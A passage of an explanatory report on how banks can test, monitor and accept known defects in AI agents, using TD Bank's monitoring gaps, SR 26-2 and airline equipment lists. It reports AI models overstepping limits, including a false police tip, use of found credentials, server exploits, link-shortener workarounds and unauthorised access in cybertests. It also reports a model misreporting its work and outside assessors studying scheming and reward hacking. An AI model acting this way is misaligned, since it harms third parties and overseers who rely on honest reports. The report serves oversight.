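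Near misses are useful because they are more common than losses. Suppose the payment agent's limits stop 20 wrong payments a month and one a year gets through. If the agent becomes twice as error-prone, the limits will stop about 40 in the first month, an increase that is hard to overlook. An increase from one to two a year getting through could easily be bad luck.

Reconciliation would have caught TD's largest gap. The bank already had counts of the transactions its payment systems processed and the transactions its monitoring software screened, and only had to compare them.

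Stress tests can reveal controls that don't work in practice. In 2021, TD Bank told the OCC, a US bank regulator, that it was monitoring Zelle, a money-transfer service. Its rules were set to flag personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped each customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days. The Department of Justice concluded that the rules covered activity that effectively could not occur. A few test transfers made to look like money laundering would have shown that the rules produced no alerts.

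A stress test should also estimate how bad the results would be under particular conditions. Lo gives the example of a fund whose value-at-risk is $10 million overall, but $100 million if the market falls by at least 5% and $1 million otherwise. Likewise, an alert agent with an overall error rate of 1% might be wrong 0.5% of the time on ordinary days and 20% of the time when a criminal group has learned what kind of explanation the agent accepts.

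These signals help only if somebody acts on them. In 2020 a TD compliance executive regularly received reports that singled out the companies of a man who was laundering hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in cash. The executive did not read the reports carefully, wrongly assuming that colleagues were getting them too. FinCEN found that the executive's only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. A bank should therefore name the person who reads each signal and decide in advance what level will require that person to investigate or stop the agent.

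### What a firm can afford to check

Firms reply, correctly, that they can't investigate every case in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. Checking all of TD's 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions by hand would have been absurd, and random sampling would not have ruled out a large number of suspicious ones. If investigators had spent 1,000 hours checking 3,000 transactions and found nothing suspicious, there could still have been up to 14.6 million suspicious ones under the 3/n rule.

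A bank can learn a good deal about hidden risk in much less staff time than the agent saves. For the alert agent, redoing 500 closed alerts a month takes 167 hours, and examining 100 below-threshold transactions takes another 33 if each needs 20 minutes. Working without the agent for one day a quarter adds an average of about 56 hours a month. Together these checks take 256 hours a month, about 8% of the 3,333 hours needed to review every alert from scratch. Reconciliation and exposure reports take little work once somebody has set them up.

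The bank will still leave most cases that raise no alert unchecked, and it has to choose which ones. It can defend that choice if it records what it isn't checking and why, and reviews the decision when its business changes. TD Bank began excluding types of transaction from its monitoring as early as 2008, and for more than a decade it never systematically reviewed whether the exclusions still made sense.

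## How known defects enter the decision

A bank usually knows about some of an AI agent's faults before it relies on the agent, and it learns of others later. Disclosed defects are faults or limitations that the developer, the bank or an outside assessor has recorded. If a bank refused every agent with a disclosed defect, it would have few to choose from, and those would mostly be agents that nobody had tested properly. Banks therefore need a way to decide which defects they can work around, under what conditions and for how long.

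### Where disclosures come from

The bank's own validation produces the most relevant findings because it uses the bank's data, tools and permissions. If the hypothetical alert agent misreads refunds as new income in 12 of 500 old alerts, the bank learns that the fault occurs in its own setting and roughly how often.

Developers can test far more behaviour than a bank can, and they publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covered how safely the models used computers and whether they engaged in "reward hacking", or earning a good score by a trick instead of doing the task.

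A bank has to convert a system card's rates to its own workload. Anthropic's monitoring of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of that model's system card. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many for one job. If the alert agent used 20 completions per alert, it would produce 200,000 a month. At a rate just below 0.01%, it would get around a restriction almost 20 times a month.

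Incident reports describe what went wrong in a real system and often what triggered it, but they seldom show how many times the system worked properly. Outside assessors may find faults that the developer missed. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on its test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

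Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The bank learns that the behaviour is possible and under what conditions it occurred. The rate isn't a forecast for the alert agent, because no bank would ask that agent to break into a network.

### Relying on a model before validation is complete

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they recommend that the bank pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

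Suppose interest rates jump and a bank needs its new model of deposit withdrawals a month early. The bank might use the model only for accounts under $100,000, warn the treasury department that nobody has tested it on a crisis, and compare the model's estimates with actual withdrawals every day.

SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents, but the same reasoning works for them. The agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation and don't specify who should accept the risk in the meantime, so a bank should decide both.

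### From a defect to a decision

Suppose the developer of the alert agent's model discloses that the model often misreads abbreviations in Polish. This defect and its numbers are invented.

The bank first records the defect, who found it, which version it was found in, and the evidence for it. If a known defect is reported only in one engineer's inbox, the people who decide how to use the agent won't know about it.

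Next, the bank checks whether its intended use can trigger the defect. It searches last month's 10,000 alerts and finds 200 with payment messages in Polish. If it had found none, it could have noted this and checked again when its customers changed. It tests the agent on 100 old alerts of this kind, and the agent gets ten wrong. At that estimated error rate of 10%, these alerts account for 20 of the agent's 100 monthly mistakes, though the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 35.

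The bank should do this work even if the developer thinks the defect won't matter in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during security tests that an outside partner had accidentally connected to the internet. In September Anthropic judged this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right about incidents this serious, but a month later Anthropic disclosed milder cases in which Claude got round access limits, one of them during a researcher's statistics project.

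The bank then estimates the harm. Most of the analysts who approve the agent's recommendations can't read Polish, so the bank should assume they catch none of these mistakes. If 19 of the 20 are needless escalations at $100 each and one is a missed launderer at $20,000, the defect costs $21,900 a month.

The bank can't repair the developer's model, so it has to add a compensating control or narrow the agent's use. It could send the 200 alerts to analysts who read Polish. At 20 minutes each, that takes 67 hours a month, which costs about $4,000 at $60 an hour. The review is well worth it if each missed launderer costs $20,000. If each costs $2,000, the harm would be $3,900 and the bank would roughly break even.

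Some defects need a control that works while the agent runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, for use in the company's tests. If a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it wouldn't help with the Polish abbreviations, because a recommendation based on a misread message looks like any other.

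Residual risk is the risk that remains after these controls. If the filter that picks out Polish messages misses 5% of them, the agent still handles ten such alerts a month and gets about one wrong. The head of financial crime compliance could accept that risk in their own name until 31 March. The end date is important because an exception without one tends to become permanent, as TD Bank's monitoring gaps did. Managers cannot accept every risk on the bank's behalf. For instance, the bank must report suspicious activity it has detected, whatever anyone has signed.

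On 31 March, or earlier if the developer releases a fix, the bank retests the agent. To support a claim that its error rate is below 1%, the agent must handle 300 Polish alerts without a mistake, and the test should include alerts the developer hasn't seen. The bank also has to retest the agent's other work, because the fix comes in a new version of the model. Hsu and colleagues hold that a model update can void or narrow a firm's claims about its agent, and they make no exception for updates meant to help.

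### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers unintended actions the company's models took on other people's websites. It sorts them into four categories and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things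 and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Whoever writes a list of prohibitions will forget something, so a bank has good reason to block everything it hasn't permitted. The alert agent has no tool for sending anything outside the bank, so it couldn't have sent the tip.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Each category suggests something for a bank to check. The bank failures in the middle column are hypothetical.

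| What Claude did | A similar failure in a bank | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a police form with invented information | An agent files a false report of suspicious activity | Whether the agent can submit anything outside the bank |
| Found working access tokens in a website's settings file and used them | An agent finds a password in a shared folder and opens restricted files | Whether anything the agent can read contains live credentials |
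| Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | An agent uses a bug in an old system to get data it was refused | Which known bugs exist in the systems it can reach |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool | An agent disguises a blocked address to get past a filter | Whether the filter examines the final destination |

Persistence could affect even an agent with read-only access. If the alert agent couldn't open a customer's payment history, it might guess what was in it and recommend closing the alert anyway. The bank can test for this by hiding the payment history in 300 old alerts and counting how often the agent reports that something is missing.

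The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Nearly all of the delay was therefore in finding the tip, and faster reporting would have saved only nine or ten days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

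Deadlines for reporting incidents usually start when somebody discovers the problem. US banks, for example, must tell their supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. A similar clause in a bank's contract with its supplier would not have helped during the first 72 days, before anyone discovered the problem, when the alert agent would have handled about 24,000 alerts. The bank should also ask how often the supplier searches its records for such actions, and should search its own records for them too.

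A bank couldn't calculate a risk from the October report. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. A bank therefore can't tell whether the rate is closer to five incidents in 1,000 runs, which would be alarming, or five in 100 million, which might not be. No independent party had verified the cases or their consequences. Anthropic had also not finished its review, and said it would report further cases.

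The low impact is not very reassuring either. The tip did little harm because the website treated it as spam, not because of anything Claude did. A bank's reports to the authorities don't go through a spam filter that might catch anything its agent made up.

Anthropic built new tooling to block such actions, and in tests the tooling blocked every case in the report. But if there were ten cases, a tool that missed a quarter of such actions would still have about a 6% chance of blocking all ten. Anthropic also knew what the cases looked like when it ran the tests, which makes the result weaker evidence. The company evidently wanted more evidence, since it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

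These measures protect Anthropic's own tests, so a bank should next ask whether any of them will protect the bank. It should also ask which of the four behaviours Anthropic has seen in the model the bank uses, at what rate per run, and how that model behaves when a bank's software refuses a request. Anthropic is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and the bank will need the rates before and after the change to know whether it worked.

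### When a defect stops a release

In late September 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic's report, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

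A bank can contain much of the second defect by taking away the agent's tools. The dishonesty is harder to contain because it weakens other controls. For example, an analyst might approve a payment partly because the agent said it had checked the account number. If the agent may be lying, the bank needs a separate record of every file the agent opened, and someone has to compare that record with what the agent said.

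OpenAI couldn't assume that all its customers would do this. A developer selling to millions of people has to consider its most careless customers, while a bank has to consider only its own systems. A defect that justifies cancelling a general release can therefore be tolerable in one closely controlled use. A developer may also release a model with a defect that is harmless to most customers but unacceptable in a payments department.

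The cancellation is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, since it gave up a more capable product. But a bank that used the predecessor should not have been reassured too quickly. Jain said the new model did worse than its predecessor in these two areas, which leaves open how often the predecessor did the same things, so the bank should have asked for both models' rates.

Authorities and customers can also restrict a system themselves. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. At the end of that month Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the breach among other concerns, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, most of them by 30 April, and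 the service returned on 28 April. A bank should do much the same with its own agents by stopping the use, setting conditions for resuming it and attaching dates.

JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT a month before the bug. Press reports linked the restriction to the bank's normal controls on outside software, not to a particular incident. A bank that has already restricted a tool has less to do when a defect is disclosed, because it only has to decide whether to keep the restriction.

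### Whether a disclosure should reassure the bank

Once a developer discloses that its agent misreads Polish, the bank can send Polish-language alerts to somebody else. The agent had the same defect before the disclosure, so in that respect the disclosure makes it safer to rely on the agent.

If the tests a bank relied on to approve an agent missed a fault that was later disclosed, they may have missed others too. This is more worrying if the tests had a good chance of finding the fault. Suppose the bank tested 300 alerts and found nothing wrong. If the fault affects one alert in 10,000, the tests had only a 3% chance of finding it, so missing it doesn't discredit them. If it affects one alert in 50, the chance was 99.8%. In that case, almost certainly either the test cases didn't resemble the bank's real work or the testers couldn't recognise a wrong answer. The bank should stop trusting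 the other test results until it knows which explanation is right.

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents had a fault of this kind. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Checking the original transcripts more closely wouldn't have helped, because the incident wasn't in them. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

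The total rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more transcripts, though the models hadn't changed. The number of disclosed defects is therefore a poor measure of an agent's quality. Suppose one supplier finds and discloses 10 of its agent's 100 defects, while another finds and discloses 30 of its agent's 40. A bank that chose the agent with fewer disclosed defects would pick the first, which has more than twice as many defects in total, including 90 that nobody knows about. If many banks did this, suppliers would learn that testing loses them customers.

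A bank can learn more from how the supplier found each defect and how long that took. It should worry more about a supplier that keeps hearing of defects from the people harmed by them than about one that finds defects in its own tests.

### Estimating how many defects remain

If two teams look for defects independently, the bank can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many both teams missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see what share of a second catch has marks.

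Suppose Team A finds 20 defects in the alert agent, Team B finds 25, and ten are on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's defects. If it also found half of all the defects, then its 25 are half the total, which must be 50:

total ≈ (20 × 25) / 10 = 50

Between them the teams found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different defects, so an estimated 15 remain.

The estimate is rough because the lists are short. Its standard error is about 7.5, so the true total could plausibly range from 35, which would mean no defects are left to find, to about 63. The estimate also depends on deciding when two descriptions refer to the same defect. If the bank accepted only eight of the ten matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to about 63.

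The more serious problem is that the two teams may look in the same places. Suppose both test the agent only in English, and another 60 defects appear only in other languages. Neither team can find those, so the lists and their overlap stay the same. The formula still gives 50, but the true total is 110, and 75 defects remain instead of 15. The estimate also comes out too low, though less severely, when some defects are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones and the overlap grows.

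Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If Team A tests mostly cash deposits and Team B mostly transfers, they might find only two of the same defects, and the formula would give 250. The bank should therefore have both teams cover the agent's whole job but choose their own methods and cases. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum, because testers tend to have similar ideas about what might go wrong.

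Anthropic's two searches found exactly the same incidents, but this is weak evidence that none were missed. The earlier work found four incidents and the wider search found the same four and no others, so the formula estimates a total of four, with none left to find. But a search that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time, and the people who designed the wider search already knew about those four.

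The estimate also counts a spelling mistake and an unauthorised payment as one defect each. A bank can use it to decide whether to keep testing, but not to work out how much harm the remaining defects could do.

### Flying with broken equipment

Airlines have a well-established way to operate with known faults. An airliner has so many parts that something minor is often broken, and grounding it every time would be wasteful. The airline therefore keeps a minimum equipment list, which states which equipment may be out of order at takeoff and under what conditions.

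The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list, for each type of aircraft, of equipment that may be broken during a flight. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser. For example, an airline may fly with a broken weather radar if forecasters expect no thunderstorms on the route. The crew can see a notice in the cockpit that the item isn't working, and the captain can still refuse to fly. Any part that matters to the safety of the aircraft and isn't on the list must work.

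Each item also has a repair deadline. Depending on the category, the airline has three, ten or 120 days after the day it discovered the fault, or a period set for that item. It can extend some deadlines but has to tell the FAA. If it misses the deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground.

The list works well because engineers write it before anything breaks. Without it, the decision would fall to a manager with 180 passengers waiting at the gate. A bank with a growing queue of alerts is under similar pressure, so it too should settle in advance which kinds of defect it can tolerate. For the alert agent, part of an invented list might be:

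| Defect | Condition for continuing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads abbreviations in one language | Analysts who read the language take those alerts | 120 days |
| Sometimes cites the wrong page of a customer's file | Analysts open the cited page before they approve | 10 days |
| Leaves some of the files it opened out of its log | A second system records every file request, and the agent handles at most 100 alerts a day | 3 days |
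| Can close an alert without approval | None; the owner switches the agent off | Immediately |

The comparison with aircraft has limits. An airline can order a new radar and fit it within ten days, but a bank has to wait for the developer to fix the model, and the developer may never do so. When the deadline passes, the bank may have to narrow the agent's use permanently or stop using it. Engineers also know an aircraft's parts and what each one does, while agents develop faults that nobody anticipated and so aren't on the list. When one appears, the bank can follow the airlines' rule that any safety-related item not on the list has to work, and suspend the affected use until someone has assessed the fault.

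Airlines also check whether one fault removes the safeguard for another. A twin-engine jet can often fly with one engine's generator broken if the backup generator works, so the airline can't leave both unrepaired. In the same way, the alert agent's Polish defect is tolerable only while the filter finds the Polish messages and the bank has people who can read them. If the filter breaks, or the last Polish-speaking analyst resigns in January, the acceptance no longer holds, even though it was signed to run until 31 March.

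## Who checks the evidence, and when it expires

The people who want to use an AI agent usually produce most of the evidence about it. In the invented example, suppose analysts spend two minutes checking each of the alert agent's recommendations instead of 20 minutes working through the alert themselves. The agent then saves 3,000 hours a month, or $180,000 at $60 an hour. The department that runs the agent loses that saving for every extra month of testing, while the harm from a missed money launderer falls mostly on people outside the bank.

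A department that tests its own agent can skew the results without being dishonest. It has to decide which old alerts go into the test, whether an ambiguous case counts as a mistake, and when to stop testing. If the agent makes eight mistakes on 500 alerts and the department argues that three were too ambiguous to count, the error rate falls from 1.6% to 1%. Each argument may be reasonable, but the department has little reason to look for mistakes among the answers it marked as correct.

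### What effective challenge requires

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies ask for effective challenge of models by people with expertise, independence and standing. The same kind of challenge suits AI agents.

For the alert agent, the expertise will probably have to come from more than one person. An AI tester would try hiding instructions to the agent in a payment message, which a former investigator might not think of, but might need the investigator to notice that a customer's "family loan" makes no sense.

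Independence depends mainly on incentives. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date isn't independent, even if they work on a different floor. The agencies warn about such conflicts between development and validation groups. But the validator shouldn't ignore the developers, who know the agent best. The validator can start with the developers' tests and then add their own cases.

Validators' standing, meaning their authority to get findings acted on, is easy to overlook. TD Bank's employees knew enough to see the gaps in its monitoring and propose closing them, but their managers could turn them down. A bank can check its own records for this problem. If validators reviewed 40 agents last year and never delayed a launch, narrowed a permission or forced a retest, the agents may all have been excellent, but more likely the validators found too little or nobody listened to them.

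The agencies say that internal auditors should evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether people follow them, but generally shouldn't repeat the validation. If auditors did the validation themselves, the bank would need somebody else to judge it. For the alert agent, an auditor would check that the validator chose the 500 alerts at random, that somebody dealt with the validator's objections, and that the version in use is the one the validator tested.

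### Asserted, self-tested and independently tested

Even a good validator works for the bank, so an outsider may want to know who tested what. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance for their Agent Reliability Profile.

| Level | What happens | What the bank may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Software compares the bank's documents with the agent's settings, and the owner signs the result; nobody runs the agent | "This is what we believe we have deployed" | That anyone has tested it |
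| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own systems | No critical control failed under the conditions tested | That the test was independent |
| 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests in the bank's systems | The same, with an outsider's confirmation | That the result is comparable with another bank's |

The first level is meant to be cheap enough to use on every agent a bank has. Hsu and colleagues suggest the third level for riskier agents. They also propose a separate benchmark, in which an assessor runs agents from several banks in one artificial environment with hidden test cases. Banks could then compare results, which might help those that can't afford much testing. But they would learn nothing more about how an agent behaves in their own systems.

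At level 3 the assessor uses the same testing program as the bank. This removes the temptation to count mistakes leniently, but if the program has no test cases in Polish, the assessor's test will have the same gap. Hsu and colleagues don't specify who would qualify as an assessor or what conflict-of-interest rules would apply. If the bank chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has an incentive to be lenient so that the bank renews the contract.

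A bank can reach a different level for each of the four parts of the operating boundary, which are the autonomy tier (T), the setting (O), the actions (A) and the controls (C). The overall level is the lowest:

overall level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside assessor has tested three parts of the alert agent's boundary:

| Part | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The assessor gave the agent out-of-scope alerts, and it passed them to a person | 3 |
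| Actions | The assessor tried to make it close a case and contact a customer, and failed | 3 |
| Controls | The assessor used the off switch and checked the log | 3 |
| Autonomy tier | The bank's manual says that an analyst properly reviews every recommendation | 1 |

The overall level is the lowest of the four, min(1, 3, 3, 3), or 1. An average would give 2.5, close to the level for an independent test, even though the analysts' review is untested. That review could let through 20 of the agent's 100 monthly mistakes, or 80, and the assessor's tests of the other three parts provide no evidence about how many.

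The bank could reach level 2 by planting errors and measuring what share is caught, and level 3 by having the assessor do this instead. Hsu and colleagues point out that even an independent test of the autonomy tier needs the bank's own approval logs, because only those logs record how its analysts actually behave.

The rule is harsh on a bank that has paid for three outside tests, because the bank gets the same overall level as if it had paid for none. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep all four levels visible. The overall level measures the quality of the evidence, not the agent, so an agent can reach level 3 and still be wrong 1% of the time.

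### Models the bank cannot look inside

A bank that buys a model remains accountable for using it but may never see its code, its training data or the method behind it. The agencies acknowledge this in SR 26-2 but still want the bank, or an outsider it hires, to validate the model. They want the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking the results.

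A bank can't realistically expect to fully understand a large language model, since even the model's developer can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer. The agencies suggest alternatives for when it isn't practical to examine a model's theory, such as comparing the model with others. The bank could run the 500 test alerts through a second agent built on another developer's model. If the two agents disagree on 15 alerts, an investigator can settle those in five hours, but the comparison won't find mistakes that both agents make.

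The bank also has to test its own additions. The alert agent combines a purchased model with the bank's instructions, tools and documents, and a fault in any of these can spoil a good model's results. The agencies ask banks to document and justify such changes as part of validation.

The bank can't answer every question by testing. For example, a test of 500 alerts would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000. Somebody with access to the training records might find the cause, but the bank has no such access. It can ask the developer for its test results, notice of changes and prompt incident reports, though a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get them.

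If the evidence is insufficient, the bank can give the agent less to do. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* summarises a draft that required a firm's controls on third-party AI to be adequate for the risk. A bank that knows little about a model could let it summarise files long before letting it close alerts.

### Outside assessors at the developers

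Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have had more access to AI developers than banks can get. Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, have what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, reports that METR's staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*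 (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks, but the comparison is too generous because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. By the standard of effective challenge, METR has the expertise and a fair degree of independence but little standing, because it can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

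METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Publication has been more of a problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the removals. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not supply the missing material, and accepted that this makes METR's work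 hard for others to verify.

OpenAI announced a similar but more limited programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their tasks at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including any that OpenAI's tests missed |
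| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outside assessors. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, but it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI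 refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but the pilot falls short of that, according to Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

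### What a bank can infer from their work

An outside assessor can help a bank decide how far to trust a developer's figures. Suppose OpenAI reports that a model deceives users in 0.1% of test runs, and Transluce finds that the test detects only half of such cases. The bank should then plan for a rate of 0.2%. It couldn't have discovered the missed cases itself, because it can't see OpenAI's tests.

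Assessors working inside the developer can also find problems that testing the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.

The same argument limits what the bank can conclude about its own agent. OpenAI's assessors focus on training and internal use, so they will not see the alert agent's credentials or learn how often it misreads a payment message. Their work can support only the developer's claims about the model, which are one input to the bank's case.

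Transluce may publish nothing about a particular behaviour because it found nothing, lacked the access to look, or saw the behaviour only in an internal model. The bank should therefore not take the lack of a published finding as reassurance. It should also read what Transluce says about the limits of its work before reading the conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because developers don't yet make standard claims about losing control of AI that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An accountant can compare a bank's stated cash with its bank statements. METR, by contrast, has to interpret evidence that it says often has several plausible explanations, so its conclusions are closer to an expert opinion than to an audit.

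### When evidence expires

Suppose the bank tests the alert agent thoroughly every January and the developer replaces the underlying model on 1 March. The new version will handle about 100,000 alerts before anyone tests it. If its error rate is 3% instead of 1%, it will make 2,000 extra mistakes. Monthly reviews would shorten the wait, but a model replaced on the second day of the month would still handle more than 9,000 alerts before the next test.

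Hsu and colleagues therefore want each Profile to list the changes that would void it. A Profile ordinarily becomes void if the agent moves to a new setting, can take a more consequential kind of action, loses a critical control or gets new access. The same happens if agents get new ways to delegate work to each other, or if a change to the model or its surrounding software could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

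They also want to distinguish these from changes that need only a partial retest, but leave open where to draw the line. For the alert agent, a bank might draw it like this:

| Change | Effect on the evidence | What the bank retests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version | Void | The agent's whole job |
| The agent gets a tool for closing alerts | Void | The whole job, under a new boundary |
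| Its read-only credential becomes one that can write | Void | The whole job, unless the bank reverses the change |
| It starts to handle business customers | Void for the wider use | The new alerts, and whether the agent still handles the old ones properly |
| It gets a read-only tool for looking up company records | Partly out of date | Alerts that use the tool, and how it combines with other tools |
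| The bank rewrites one policy the agent consults | Partly out of date | Alerts the policy affects |
| Each analyst's load rises from 60 alerts a day to 250 | Partly out of date | The catch rate |
| Somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the staff manual | None | Nothing |

The increase in workload is easy to miss because the software has not changed. But the increase could do more harm than a new tool, because it may turn a proper review into a formality.

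A list of triggers works only if the bank notices when one occurs. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version, which solves most of the problem. Otherwise, the bank can run the same 60 old alerts through the agent every night. If an unannounced update alters 5% of the agent's answers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 will change. The bank first has to measure how often the answers vary without an update, or it will keep investigating false alarms.

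Fixed expiry dates are still useful for changes that nobody can list, such as launderers inventing a new method. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, the Profile of an agent that reviews alerts lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also suggest that a Profile could lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it. That would at least stop a forgotten agent from keeping its approval indefinitely.

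### A vendor updates the payment-exceptions agent

Hsu and colleagues show how this would work with an agent that handles payment exceptions, which are payments that a bank's systems can't process automatically, for example because the name and account number don't match. The vendor has tested the product on this kind of work. The bank's own policy says no agent may move money by itself or contact a customer without a person's approval.

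The bank sets the agent up at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. The agent can read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but can't move money or contact anyone outside the bank. The bank has tested the agent, so its Profile is at level 2. The agent's credential refers to the Profile, so the payments platform can check which agent is calling and what it may do. When the agent tries to move money, software blocks and logs the attempt.

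Then the vendor releases a new version of the model. This change is on the Profile's list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The committee responsible for the agent sees the suspension in the bank's inventory the same day.

The committee still has to decide who handles the exceptions during a retest. If there are 200 a day and each takes a person 15 minutes, a five-day retest would require 250 hours of manual work, or about six extra people for the week. The bank can avoid this by staying on the old version if the vendor keeps it running.

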